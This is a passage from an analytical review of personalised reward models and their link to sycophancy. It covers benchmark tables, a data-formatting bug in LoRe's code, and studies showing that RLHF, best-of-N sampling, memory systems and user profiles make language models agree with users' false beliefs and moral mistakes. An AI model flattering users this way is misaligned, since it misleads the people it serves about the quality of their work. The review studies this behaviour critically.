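| Comparisons from each new user | Existing reward model | Shared part only | Shared and personal parts | Effect of the personal part |
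| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to a new user never helped. The drop in performance after five comparisons is smaller than its spread across three runs, so it is only weak evidence of harm. Some harm would be unsurprising, because a model that closely fits five choices also fits what was accidental about them.

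Another test used the control suggested earlier for simulated users, comparing each user's own weights with those of another user chosen at random. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own weights predicted her choices no better than the other user's weights did.

The shared part is usable but hard to interpret. It does not simply reward length, since always choosing the longer response would have been right only 50.8% of the time. Of eleven named concepts, it matched confidence best, but only weakly. The concepts' directions also depended on which language model wrote the example texts. For repetition, texts from two models gave partly opposed directions.

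The shared part is learned from the people in one dataset, so it may not fit people in another. When Eldagla and colleagues applied the shared part learned from PRISM to Community Alignment, it got 59.8% of the comparisons right, fewer than the existing reward model did. The two datasets differ in their participants, questions and responses, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the result.

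### Finding preferences planted in the data

A method may find no personal preferences because there are none, or because it can't detect them. To check whether RBD could detect them, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on 60 invented users who had conflicting tastes and all judged the same responses. RBD worked well, and a user's own weights were about 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's.

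They also planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data. For each comparison, they took the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses, removed any existing preference along one chosen direction, and added an artificial one, so that half the users favoured that direction and half favoured its opposite. With 15 comparisons per user, RBD's accuracy rose from 54% without the planted preference to 83% with it. PRISM therefore has enough comparisons per person for RBD to find a preference of this kind.

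But the planted preference was strong. It was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, and it lay entirely in one direction out of 4,096. If a typical difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, its component along each would be about 1/64 of its total size, so the planted component was about 32 times larger. This comparison is rough because real differences are not spread evenly, but few natural preferences are likely to stand out as much.

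Eldagla and colleagues therefore say they cannot rule out individual preferences that are weaker or encoded differently. RBD could also miss a preference that depends on hidden context, such as the student's deadline. The existing network may also have lost some of the distinctions that people differ on, because developers trained it to score responses for people in general. RBD reads the network's representations but doesn't change them.

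### The error in LoRe's released code

Eldagla and colleagues found two mistakes when they ran LoRe's published code. The more serious one was that the code stored each preferred response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a Python list. As a result, the reward model received each rejected response with square brackets, quotation marks and commas around it.

A model could then identify the rejected response by its brackets, without any information about the question or the user. Held-out comparisons didn't expose the problem because their rejected responses had brackets too, and accuracy on them reached about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model.

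The other mistake affected an optional part of LoRe's training that keeps its basis functions close to the direction in which an existing reward model scores responses. The code should have read this direction from the model's final scoring layer but instead read a column of numbers from an internal layer. Eldagla and colleagues corrected the mistake and left the option off when they compared LoRe with RBD.

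They say private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates that the formatting error explains why the published accuracies were higher than theirs. This account is second-hand, but the experiment itself clearly shows the effect of the correction. The error was in how the data was prepared and does not show that LoRe's formula is wrong.

With the correction, LoRe still scored 3.2 percentage points below the existing reward model on Community Alignment. It got 99.5% of its training comparisons right but only 61% of the held-out ones, so it had largely memorised the users' choices. RBD, which penalises large weights, got 72.5% of the training comparisons and 67% of the held-out ones right. Since RBD is Eldagla and colleagues' own method, LoRe's results in other groups' studies are a useful check.

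Later tests of LoRe show no sign of the error. Lee, Kweon and colleagues measured an accuracy of 60.0% for LoRe on PRISM. They don't state whether they prepared the data with LoRe's released code, but none of the accuracies they report for PRISM is above 63%, and we would expect close to 98% with the brackets in place. Xu and colleagues, who proposed PerSPL, did not use PRISM. In their tests, LoRe scored between 65% and 68% on one set of human choices and about 80% on another, where an existing reward model did nearly as well.

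### Gains on other recorded choices

Several methods have predicted real people's choices more accurately than a single reward model. The table shows accuracy in per cent for new users. The results for VRF come from Lee, Kweon and colleagues, and those for PerSPL and Meta Reward Modeling from Xu and colleagues. In each row, the single model is a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everybody's comparisons.

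| Method | Choices | New users | Comparisons from each | Single model | Personalised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VRF | PRISM | 623 | About 10 | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| VRF | Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 60.4 | 62.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3 | 69.8 |
| PerSPL | Summaries of Reddit posts | 20 | 50 | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Chatbot Arena | 19 | 12 | 78.1 | 77.2 |
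| PerSPL | Chatbot Arena | 19 | 12 | 78.1 | 81.0 |

The gains of five to six points on the Reddit summaries were measured against a weak baseline, the single model. Its accuracy varied by about four points from run to run, and on average it did slightly worse than the existing reward model did without any fitting.

The results also depend heavily on how a model is trained. With its two additions switched off, PerSPL is essentially another way of training LoRe, but it predicted 69.5% of the original users' comparisons correctly, compared with 65.3% for LoRe's own code. This four-point gap cannot come from a better account of how people differ, because both used the same formula and comparisons. Some of the advantage over the single model may also come from better training. Switching on PerSPL's additions, which include the use of unlabelled responses, raised its accuracy from 69.5% to 70.7%.

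On Chatbot Arena, Meta Reward Modeling did worse than the single model. PerSPL beat the single model by 2.9 points, but the whole test had only 571 comparisons from 38 people. If about half of these came from the new users, the gain amounts to eight or nine comparisons. Xu and colleagues' confidence intervals mostly support PerSPL's lead over the strongest of the other methods, but they come from resampling five training runs, so they do not show whether another 38 people would give the same result.

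VRF's test on PRISM is the most informative because it includes over 600 new users. The gain of 1.4 points is somewhat larger than the variation between runs, but most of it may not come from personalisation. When Lee, Kweon and colleagues replaced VRF's uncertainty-aware training rule with the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty, accuracy for new users fell to 58.1%, below that of the single model. VRF's lead over PAL, its best competitor, was also largest, at 1.9 points, when each user had supplied only one comparison.

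One comparison reveals very little about a person, so a lead that is largest after a single comparison is more likely to come from what VRF has learned about people in general. Lee, Kweon and colleagues similarly credit the shared basis, which they say lets users with little data benefit from collective knowledge.

VRF also assigned better probabilities. On PRISM, its average penalty was 0.635, compared with 0.686 for the single model. The single model barely beat the 0.693 that a model would get by predicting 50% every time. It picked the right response 60% of the time but was far too confident when it was wrong. Better probabilities help a system decide whether to ask another question, but a model can improve them by becoming more cautious, without learning anything about the user.

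On PRISM, VRF gained between one and two points over a single model, while RBD's personal weights predicted choices no better than another person's. These results are compatible. VRF retrained its whole network, so it may have picked up differences that RBD's fixed representations don't capture, or its gain may come from a better shared reward. Testing VRF again without its personal information, as Eldagla and colleagues did with RBD, would help to decide between these explanations.

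### Text that users wrote themselves

People also reveal their tastes in what they write. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses nine datasets that contain a text by each user, such as an explanation of why an item suits that person. A language model reads the user's history and writes candidate texts, and a small network picks one. The ROUGE-L score measures how much of the user's own wording appears in the chosen text in the same order.

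Picking the best candidate by the score itself gave better results as the number of candidates grew, while picking with general reward models of eight billion parameters hardly improved results after the first few. So the language model could already write texts close to the user's own, and the difficulty was in finding them. The small network, with at most 30 million parameters, picked better candidates than these reward models on all nine datasets.

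Ma and colleagues also compared it with six personalised methods, including LoRe, PReF, PAL, VPL and SynthesizeMe, on explanations of recommendations. They report that it matched the personalised reward models that learn from a user's comparisons, although it had none. This suggests that a person's history, where one exists, may replace comparisons. But the researchers had to construct the comparisons in this test because users had not made them, so the results do not show how well the methods learn from real picks.

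Resemblance to a user's own writing is also an odd target. The student is unlikely to want comments on her essay that sound as if she wrote them. A system that copies her style has learned her writing habits, which may have little to do with what she wants from an assistant.

### Trials in which people judged fitted responses

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO, which puts a user's comparisons into the prompt, on 50 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants came in equal numbers from different continents and genders. Each participant first labelled some pairs of responses, then saw new questions, each with a response from FSPO and one from another model in random order. The study used 11 questions.

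Participants preferred FSPO's response to the original language model's 68.2% of the time, and to that of a model fine-tuned on responses with varied viewpoints 72.3% of the time. Singh and colleagues calculate that chance would very rarely produce such a result. Their test treats every judgment as independent, but one person's answers to several questions are probably related, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the calculation implies. Still, those answers would have to be strongly related for chance to explain a preference of this size.

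It is unclear how much of the preference came from personalisation. In the simulations, a model fine-tuned without the few-shot setup already achieved much of the gain. Singh and colleagues did not include such a model in the human trial, so general improvement could again explain much of the result.

Singh and colleagues also deliberately avoided questions about values in the trial, choosing matters such as travel instead, because personalising political or moral answers might reinforce users' biases. They did not follow participants over time, so the trial shows that people liked recommendations fitted to their picks, but not whether they would endorse them later.

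Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, which chooses its questions to learn as much as possible about the user. After each person had answered ten questions, it steered GPT-4o towards responses with a high predicted reward for that person. People preferred these to GPT-4o's default responses 67% of the time. Because the comparison was again with an unpersonalised model, the steering could have helped either by suiting responses to the individual or by giving them qualities that most people like.

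Win rates like these can also understate how often the fitted response was better for someone. Suppose a person picks the response she really prefers 80% of the time, as the repeated judgments described earlier would imply. If the fitted response is better for her in a share f of cases, it wins with probability 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f), so a win rate of 67% means that f is about 78%.

The human test of BPM, which mixes specialist models, is much smaller. Shen and colleagues had one of the paper's authors judge stories in two assigned roles, a picture-book reader and a magazine editor. The system learned from 100 comparisons for each role, and the author then preferred the stories fitted to whichever role he or she was playing. This confirms that the system can learn from a person's choices, not only a language model's. But because the author was playing roles, the test doesn't show how the method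 handles anyone's own preferences.

### Why fitted responses can win when predictions don't improve

The live trials and the recorded choices measure different things. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses a model favours, so correct personal information may not change it if the responses differ mainly in a quality that everyone cares about.

Suppose User A likes formality and User B dislikes it. A's reward is an answer's quality plus 0.5 times its formality, and B's is the quality minus 0.5 times the formality. In a recorded comparison, one answer is 1 point better in quality and 0.4 points more formal. Its lead is 1.2 points for A and 0.8 for B, so A picks it 77% of the time and B picks it 69% of the time. A model with no information about their tastes gives the answer a lead of 1 point and predicts that both users will pick it. If all the recorded comparisons are like this one,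 adding each user's taste for formality to the model doesn't make its predictions more accurate.

If a system writes two answers of equal quality that differ by 3 points in formality, A prefers the formal one by 1.5 points and picks it 82% of the time, while B picks the casual one just as often. A live trial can reveal a preference that hardly shows in recorded choices because the system can write responses that differ in the way that matters to the user. PReF also presents users with comparisons that bring out such differences, whereas researchers who use recorded choices have to take the comparisons they find.

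A general improvement in the responses could explain the wins just as easily as personal preferences. If fine-tuning or steering makes every response 0.75 points better for everybody, people will choose the new response 68% of the time. A model fitted to recorded choices would then show the same improvement in its shared part, and its personal part would contribute nothing, which is the pattern Eldagla and colleagues found.

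The tests also cover different topics: PRISM contains many questions about contested values, while FSPO's trial covered only recommendations. People may well differ more clearly about holidays than about what makes a good answer to a moral question, since someone who disagrees with an answer can still think it fair and well argued. If so, personalisation would work better for tastes than for the values it is supposed to capture. We can't tell from the existing tests, because they also differ in their methods, comparisons and measures of success.

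A live trial could use the same control as before to separate personal fit from general improvement. Each participant would compare a response fitted to her own picks with one that the same system had fitted to someone else's. Of these trials, only BPM's had this design, and one author filled both roles.

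## Experiments on personalisation and sycophancy

People may prefer a personalised response because it suits their taste or because it tells them they are right. A system that learns from a few comparisons can easily fail to distinguish these reasons. Suppose a HyRe ensemble had only two heads, one that rewards accurate replies, including those that correct the user, and one that rewards replies that agree with the user. If the user is a student asking about her essay, both heads favour the same reply when she is right and differ only when she is mistaken.

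She is right in four of her five comparisons and picks the reply that both heads favour. In the fifth, she wrongly believes that her third paragraph is consistent with her first, and she picks the reply that agrees with her. The accuracy head has mispredicted one of her picks and the agreement head none, so HyRe's rule gives the agreement head 73% of the weight. If each head scores the reply it favours one point above the other, the ensemble scores the agreeing reply 0.46 points above the accurate one whenever she is mistaken. Before her picks, it would have scored the two replies equally.

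Her fifth pick is poor evidence that she likes agreement, because she may have thought the agreeing reply was the accurate one. Even someone who cares only about accuracy will reject a correction she doesn't believe. If corrections convince the student 30% of the time, she picks the agreeing reply in 70% of the comparisons that separate the two heads. After ten such comparisons, the agreement head has typically made four fewer mistakes, which gives it 98% of the weight. The system has then treated her beliefs about her essay as evidence of what she wants from feedback.

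### When optimisation increases agreement

How often the assistant then agrees with her mistakes also depends on how it uses the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training makes agreement more common. They use the idealised case described earlier, in which training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales. For a prompt that reveals a false belief, they divide the original model's possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Agreement becomes more common exactly when

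E[e^(βr) | agrees] > E[e^(βr) | corrects]

Both averages are over the original model's responses. When β is small, the condition is that agreeing responses have a higher average reward. In the student's case, they all score 0.46 points higher. If the original model agreed with her mistake 20% of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to 28%, and training with β = 10 raises it to 96%. If the original model is confident enough that it almost never agrees with a particular false belief, moderate training has few agreeing responses to promote.

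With stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average, so a developer who compares only average rewards can miss an increase in agreement. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 3. Agreeing responses average only 0.3 points, so weak training makes agreement rarer. At β = 2, however, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 5.6, because the responses that score 3 gain so much probability.

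Best-of-N sampling similarly amplifies agreement when agreeing responses are overrepresented among those with the highest rewards. If 20% of candidate responses agree with the student's mistake and these always score highest, the best of 4 agrees with her 59% of the time and the best of 16 agrees 97%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the comparisons. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of people preferring agreement to correction are positive. Corrections can therefore get the higher reward even if people choose agreement most of the time. For example, if people choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

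To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On these prompts, choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy, while on the others it reduced it, as the theory predicts.

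They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/β) log(E[e^(βr) | agrees] / E[e^(βr) | corrects]))

This penalty stops training from increasing agreement while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. Shapira and colleagues did not test the formula, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

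For the student, the penalty would be 0.46. If she made five such picks instead of one, the agreeing reply's lead would grow to 0.99 points, and that penalty would be too small. A personalised system would need to recalculate the penalty as a user's weights change. It would also need to detect agreement and identify the belief as false. Agreement is often implicit, and a system trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

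### Agreement in human preference data

People who label comparisons may favour responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreement seems supportive, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, and that independent judges would produce a less sycophantic reward. If they are right, this is a problem for personalisation, because a user who compares answers to her own questions is always both the prompt writer and the judge.

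Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how strongly existing human preference comparisons favour responses that agree with the user. Their automated grader labels each claim a user makes as valid, invalid, contested or one of several other types, and scores each response from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. In one check, the grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 275 of 299 responses. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

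| Claims in the prompt | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Across all claims, people favoured the more agreeable response only slightly. In every dataset, the two responses were most often equally agreeable, including 70% of the time in Community Alignment. People also favoured agreement with valid factual claims, which is what an assistant should learn. These results count against the simple theory that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them.

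But the datasets differ widely in the bottom row, which corresponds to the student's fifth comparison. Chatbot Arena's users, who mostly judge answers to their own messages, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture about people who label their own prompts but doesn't confirm it, because the datasets also differ in their participants, questions and instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment may lead people to judge with values in mind, whereas Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the answer they like best.

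The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect either. The preference for agreement was stronger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 points) but weaker in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5 points).

These averages may also hide differences between people that matter for personalisation. When the gap is near zero, some people may favour agreement and others correction, and a personalised reward model would adapt to each. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analyse the comparisons by type of claim, not by person, and they don't train a model on them. They point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, people may prefer agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on their choices may still learn that agreement is good in general. The student's first four picks are ambiguous in the same way.

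### Agreement in grading instructions

AI judges can introduce the same problem, which matters for systems like HyRe that learn from AI-labelled comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Anthropic's language model Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony included rewarding replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

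The researchers chose 20 values whose instructions were likely to favour agreement. For each value, they trained two copies of a small language model, one with instructions that emphasised the value and one with instructions that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to emphasise the opposites and 37.9% for a model trained with neutral instructions. Emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 percentage points.

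The three-point effect is small, given that the values were chosen to produce an effect, and values chosen at random moved agreement in both directions. But the gap was still growing, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500. The experiment shows that a grading rule with a reputable name can reward agreement, and that training can amplify it. Designers using a method such as BPM have to name the rewards in advance, and could include such a rule by accident.

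### Profiles and conversation histories

Most experiments on personalisation and sycophancy change what the model reads about the user without changing the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with an invented user, for example by appealing to authority or emotion. They sent the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that user. The profile increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average.

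Every model became more sycophantic when given the user's own profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so simply adding a profile does not explain the increase. Baseline rates of sycophancy ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so the choice of model made more difference than the profile did.

Conversation histories had smaller effects. Without a profile, a long conversation typical of an invented user raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when it came from a different persona. An equally long series of questions about mathematics, science and programming lowered it by 1.5 points. When that series came between the matching profile and the message, the total increase fell from 7.0 points to 2.4. This may be because the profile has less influence when it is further from the message.

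How open users seemed to disagreement mattered more than these additions. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of messages from users who invited it. The effect of a profile was almost the same whether a mistake would have medium or serious consequences for the user.

These numbers probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The invented users express their preferences more clearly than real people do, and the researchers wrote each message to be relevant to the profile. One of the graders also belongs to the family of models under test.

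Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations instead. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot whatever they normally would, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum's members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

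The models answered with no context, with a student's whole conversation history, or with a short memory profile the researchers extracted from that history. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, when context was added.

| Model | No context | With the conversation history | With a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
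| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profiles contained less information than the full histories but had much larger effects on three models. One reason may be that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may matter more than the user's details. Their other results support this. Agreement didn't increase with how accurately a model could describe the student's personality. For three models, unrelated conversations with no information about any user also increased sycophancy, by 5 to 15 points.

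That last result differs from the small decrease that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found after the mathematics and science questions. The two studies used different models and texts, so it is unclear whether long contexts in general make models more agreeable. The result for Llama 4 Scout is also uncertain, because the model produced nonsense with 38% of the students' histories and the researchers left those out.

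GPT 5.1 was an exception. It was sycophantic in 41% of its answers even without information about the user, so it wasn't generally resistant to agreeing, but adding that information made no significant difference. Giving a model a history or profile therefore doesn't inevitably make it more sycophantic. The test doesn't show what OpenAI did differently, and other ways of personalising the model might still have an effect.

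Jain and colleagues also tested a subtler form of mirroring by asking two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, to explain a possible government policy on each of ten political topics. Each student rated how closely the explanations reflected their own views. Explanations written with the student's history were no closer to those views on average than explanations written without it. But when the model could infer the student's politics accurately, explanations written with the history were closer by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, whereas knowing the user had not mattered in the personal conflicts.

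This kind of mirroring is less clearly a fault. An explanation of tax policy that starts from what the reader cares about may help her understand it. Mirroring becomes a problem if she asks for an overview and gets only the proposals her side favours. The students' ratings can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how close an explanation is to a person's views and not whether it leaves anything out.

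### Advice and debate

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) measured warmth and deference separately, because a model can become warmer without deferring more to the user on substance. Nine models answered the same questions with and without a randomly chosen persona, which described traits such as age, education and personality. The models got no instructions on how to use the persona. GPT-4o-mini then compared each pair of responses on several qualities. If the persona had no effect, the response written with it would be preferred in about half of the comparisons.

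When people asked for personal advice, the response written with the persona was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and hedged more in 70%, but it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 27%. With a persona, the models were gentler but also more likely to question how the user saw things. Eight of the nine models questioned the user's view more when they had a persona.

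This could be good personalisation. A student who asks how to make herself work harder might be told kindly that she is anxious, not lazy. However, the researchers assigned the personas at random, and the judge had no information about whether any of the new explanations were right. A model that attributes an introvert's problem to her introversion also questions her view, but its explanation may be no more accurate than hers.

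Kelley and Riedl also tested moral conflicts from the Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. Personas again made the responses warmer and more hesitant but didn't change how much blame the models assigned to the user. Jain and colleagues found large effects with memory profiles, but they told the models to personalise their answers, and Kelley and Riedl did not. The studies also used different models, and Kelley and Riedl's personas were unrelated to the conflicts. Neither study tests whether the instruction explains the difference in results, but if it does, developers could reduce sycophancy by rewording it, which would be much easier than retraining a model.

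The results were less reassuring in debates, where the models argued for a position and the user then said they strongly agreed or disagreed. In 70% of pairs, the response written with a persona was more open to the user's opinion. In a control test with one model, adding the same amount of neutral text had no effect, while demographic details alone had nearly the full effect. Models were also more open to personas who seemed to want validation.

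Reasonable people disagree on many of the topics, so openness is not always a failure. In a stricter test, one copy of a model defended a position for ten rounds while another copy attacked it. The defender didn't give in significantly more often when it knew the attacker's persona than when it faced a generic attacker. But when the attacker also invented personal experiences to fit the persona, the odds that the defender switched sides were about 2.4 times as high.

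Kelley and Riedl repeated the ten-round test with advice about long-term goals. In each scenario, the user's immediate preference conflicted with a goal. For example, a user might want to avoid injury but prefer extreme workouts. The student is in a similar situation, since she wants to become a better writer but keeps picking praise. The odds that the model sided with the immediate preference were about 4.6 times as high when the arguments were based on personal experience as when they were generic. A persona alone again made no difference.

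It is harder to say whether the defender was wrong to give in. Personal experience can be good evidence about what will work for someone, and the researchers had told the defender that it could reconsider. But the attacker had instructions to keep arguing whatever the defender said, and a model that can't distinguish persistence from a real reason will give in to both. On multiple-choice questions with known answers, personas didn't systematically increase sycophancy. The models mainly responded to being challenged, whoever the user was.

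### Stored memories and attempts to limit them

A personal assistant usually stores facts about the user and retrieves some of them before answering. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested four such memory systems with several language models. The benchmark has 1,700 items about 20 users, including 400 on sycophancy. In some of these, the user makes a false factual claim related to her interests. In others, she takes an exaggerated moral position and invites the model to agree. A language model scored each response from 0 (complete sycophancy) to 100 (complete resistance). The table shows scores without memory and the range across the four memory systems.

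| Model | False statements, no memory | False statements, with memory | Moral positions, no memory | Moral positions, with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 38–44 | 83 | 43–51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89 | 56–62 | 88 | 56–67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 | 52–60 | 94 | 50–60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 41–57 | 92 | 55–61 |

Every memory system made all four models in the table much more sycophantic. None of the four was at the frontier by 2026. These drops are far larger than the effect of a profile in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different scales and models. Hu and colleagues built the questions from the users' profiles, so the stored memories were nearly always relevant to the sycophantic answer.

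A third kind of item tests whether the model claims to remember an event that never happened. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 68 without memory to between 22 and 27 with memory. An assistant may therefore confirm a false memory more readily when it has a record it could check.

The memory systems seem to retrieve too much. They returned many stored facts even when a question had nothing to do with the user's past conversations. After adjusting for length, the models' attention to the retrieved text was more than twice their attention to the question. Attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer, but this result is consistent with the drop in scores.

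Hu and colleagues also tested five remedies, each of which adds a step between retrieving memories and answering. Three prompt the model to judge whether the memories are relevant, for example with a reminder or worked examples, and two condense the memories first. For GPT-4o-mini, the stronger methods improved the overall benchmark score by up to 20% but reduced performance on a separate test of remembering the user by up to 8.5%. The gentler ones preserved performance on the memory test but improved the benchmark score by at most 6.7%.

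No method brought the score close to that of the same model without memory. Three quarters of the benchmark's items test for irrelevant or repetitive personal references, so a better overall score doesn't necessarily mean less sycophancy. Irrelevant references are easy to remove by filtering out unrelated memories. The student's record of liking praise is harder to filter out, because it is relevant to how she wants feedback even when it shouldn't affect the verdict.

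### Training on a group's opinions

In all the experiments with profiles, histories and memories, the model had information about the user when it answered. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put the personalisation into the model's weights instead. They divided respondents to American opinion surveys into 13 overlapping groups, such as Democrats, Republicans and people with low incomes. For each group, they built comparisons in which the preferred reply argued for the group's most common answer and the rejected reply for a different one.

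They then trained four small models on each group's comparisons, mainly by direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. On held-out questions where groups disagreed, the trained models chose their own group's most common answer 41% of the time and another group's 28% of the time. Before training, both figures were 29%.

Zhao and colleagues measured sycophancy with factual questions and Reddit conflicts that gave no clue to the user's group. Any change therefore came from the training and not from the model detecting the user's group. They know of no earlier work that isolates this effect.

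Personalisation made the models more sycophantic in some ways and less in others. Training on Democrats' answers made three of the four models more validating towards the people in the conflicts, while training on Republicans' answers made all four less validating. The models trained on Democrats' answers also gave up fewer correct answers when the user challenged them. How readily a model accepted a user's false factual belief didn't depend clearly on the group. Because these changes partly cancelled out, averaging the seven measures hid at least half of the change.

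Some of these changes may not be sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues note that the model trained on Democrats' answers judged people in the conflicts more critically than the one trained on Republicans' answers, but also affirmed them more warmly. It may have learned that group's views about families and obligations and applied them to everyone. The researchers trained only one version of each model, so some differences between groups could also be due to chance variation in training.

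The test comes closest to a reward fitted to one user, because the models learned from comparisons. But the models weren't fitted to the Reddit users, whereas the student would be talking to a system fitted to her own picks, which is the situation that matters most for a personal assistant. If that system has learned her opinions, it will agree with her even without any general tendency to agree with people.

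None of these experiments fits a reward to one person's comparisons and then measures sycophancy towards that person. Most change the text a model reads, so their effects may not carry over to a fitted reward. A profile can prompt a language model to infer what a person wants to hear, whereas HyRe can't favour agreement on a question where every head favours correction. But the public reward models favoured agreement on 30–40% of prompts, which suggests that some heads would favour agreement on many questions.

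A direct test seems feasible. Participants could compare replies to their own questions, some of which rest on a mistake. The researchers would fit a reward to each person's picks and use it to choose replies to new questions that rest on other mistakes. If these replies agreed with the person's mistakes more than replies chosen using a reward fitted to someone else's picks, personalisation itself would be responsible.

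### Adapting to a genuine preference

A defender of personalisation can object that much of this evidence treats good service as a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition of sycophancy already allows for genuine preferences, and Jain and colleagues warn that removing all mirroring would also remove legitimate personalisation and the empathy that users value. They argue that an assistant can consider how someone sees herself and still offer constructive guidance.

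The objection is right about manner, and about the user's own goals and values. If the student writes that her faith shapes her choice of university, the assistant should help her choose with that in mind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader covers only claims it can check in some way, so it doesn't measure sycophancy about taste, values or most advice. Personalisation is easiest to justify in these areas, but it is also hardest there to tell whether agreement has gone too far.

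But the objection doesn't justify the agreement head, because whether the third paragraph contradicts the first doesn't depend on what the student likes to hear. If she asked for nothing but encouragement the night before a deadline, an assistant that complied wouldn't mislead her, because she would know what she was getting. A system that infers the same preference from her picks may give her the same praise while she believes it is an assessment.

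One compromise is to personalise tone and leave judgments of accuracy to a shared reward. Kelley and Riedl's advice experiments suggest that tone and judgment can change independently, since the models became warmer while questioning the user more. Kelley and Riedl add that real users may still interpret warm, hesitant answers as agreement. The compromise would also be difficult to implement with HyRe, because its heads are unlabelled. Named rewards would make it easier to separate tone from accuracy, provided that a reward called "supportiveness" measures tone and doesn't also penalise correcting the user.

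## Deployed assistants that adapt to their users

OpenAI's ChatGPT adapts to a user mainly by giving its language model information about that user. This information can come from past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* (current in October 2026). Saved memories are details that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT kept because they seemed useful. Custom instructions are directions the user writes. If a student mentions in March that criticism discourages her, that remark can affect the comments ChatGPT gives on her essay in May.

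### From saved notes to background summaries

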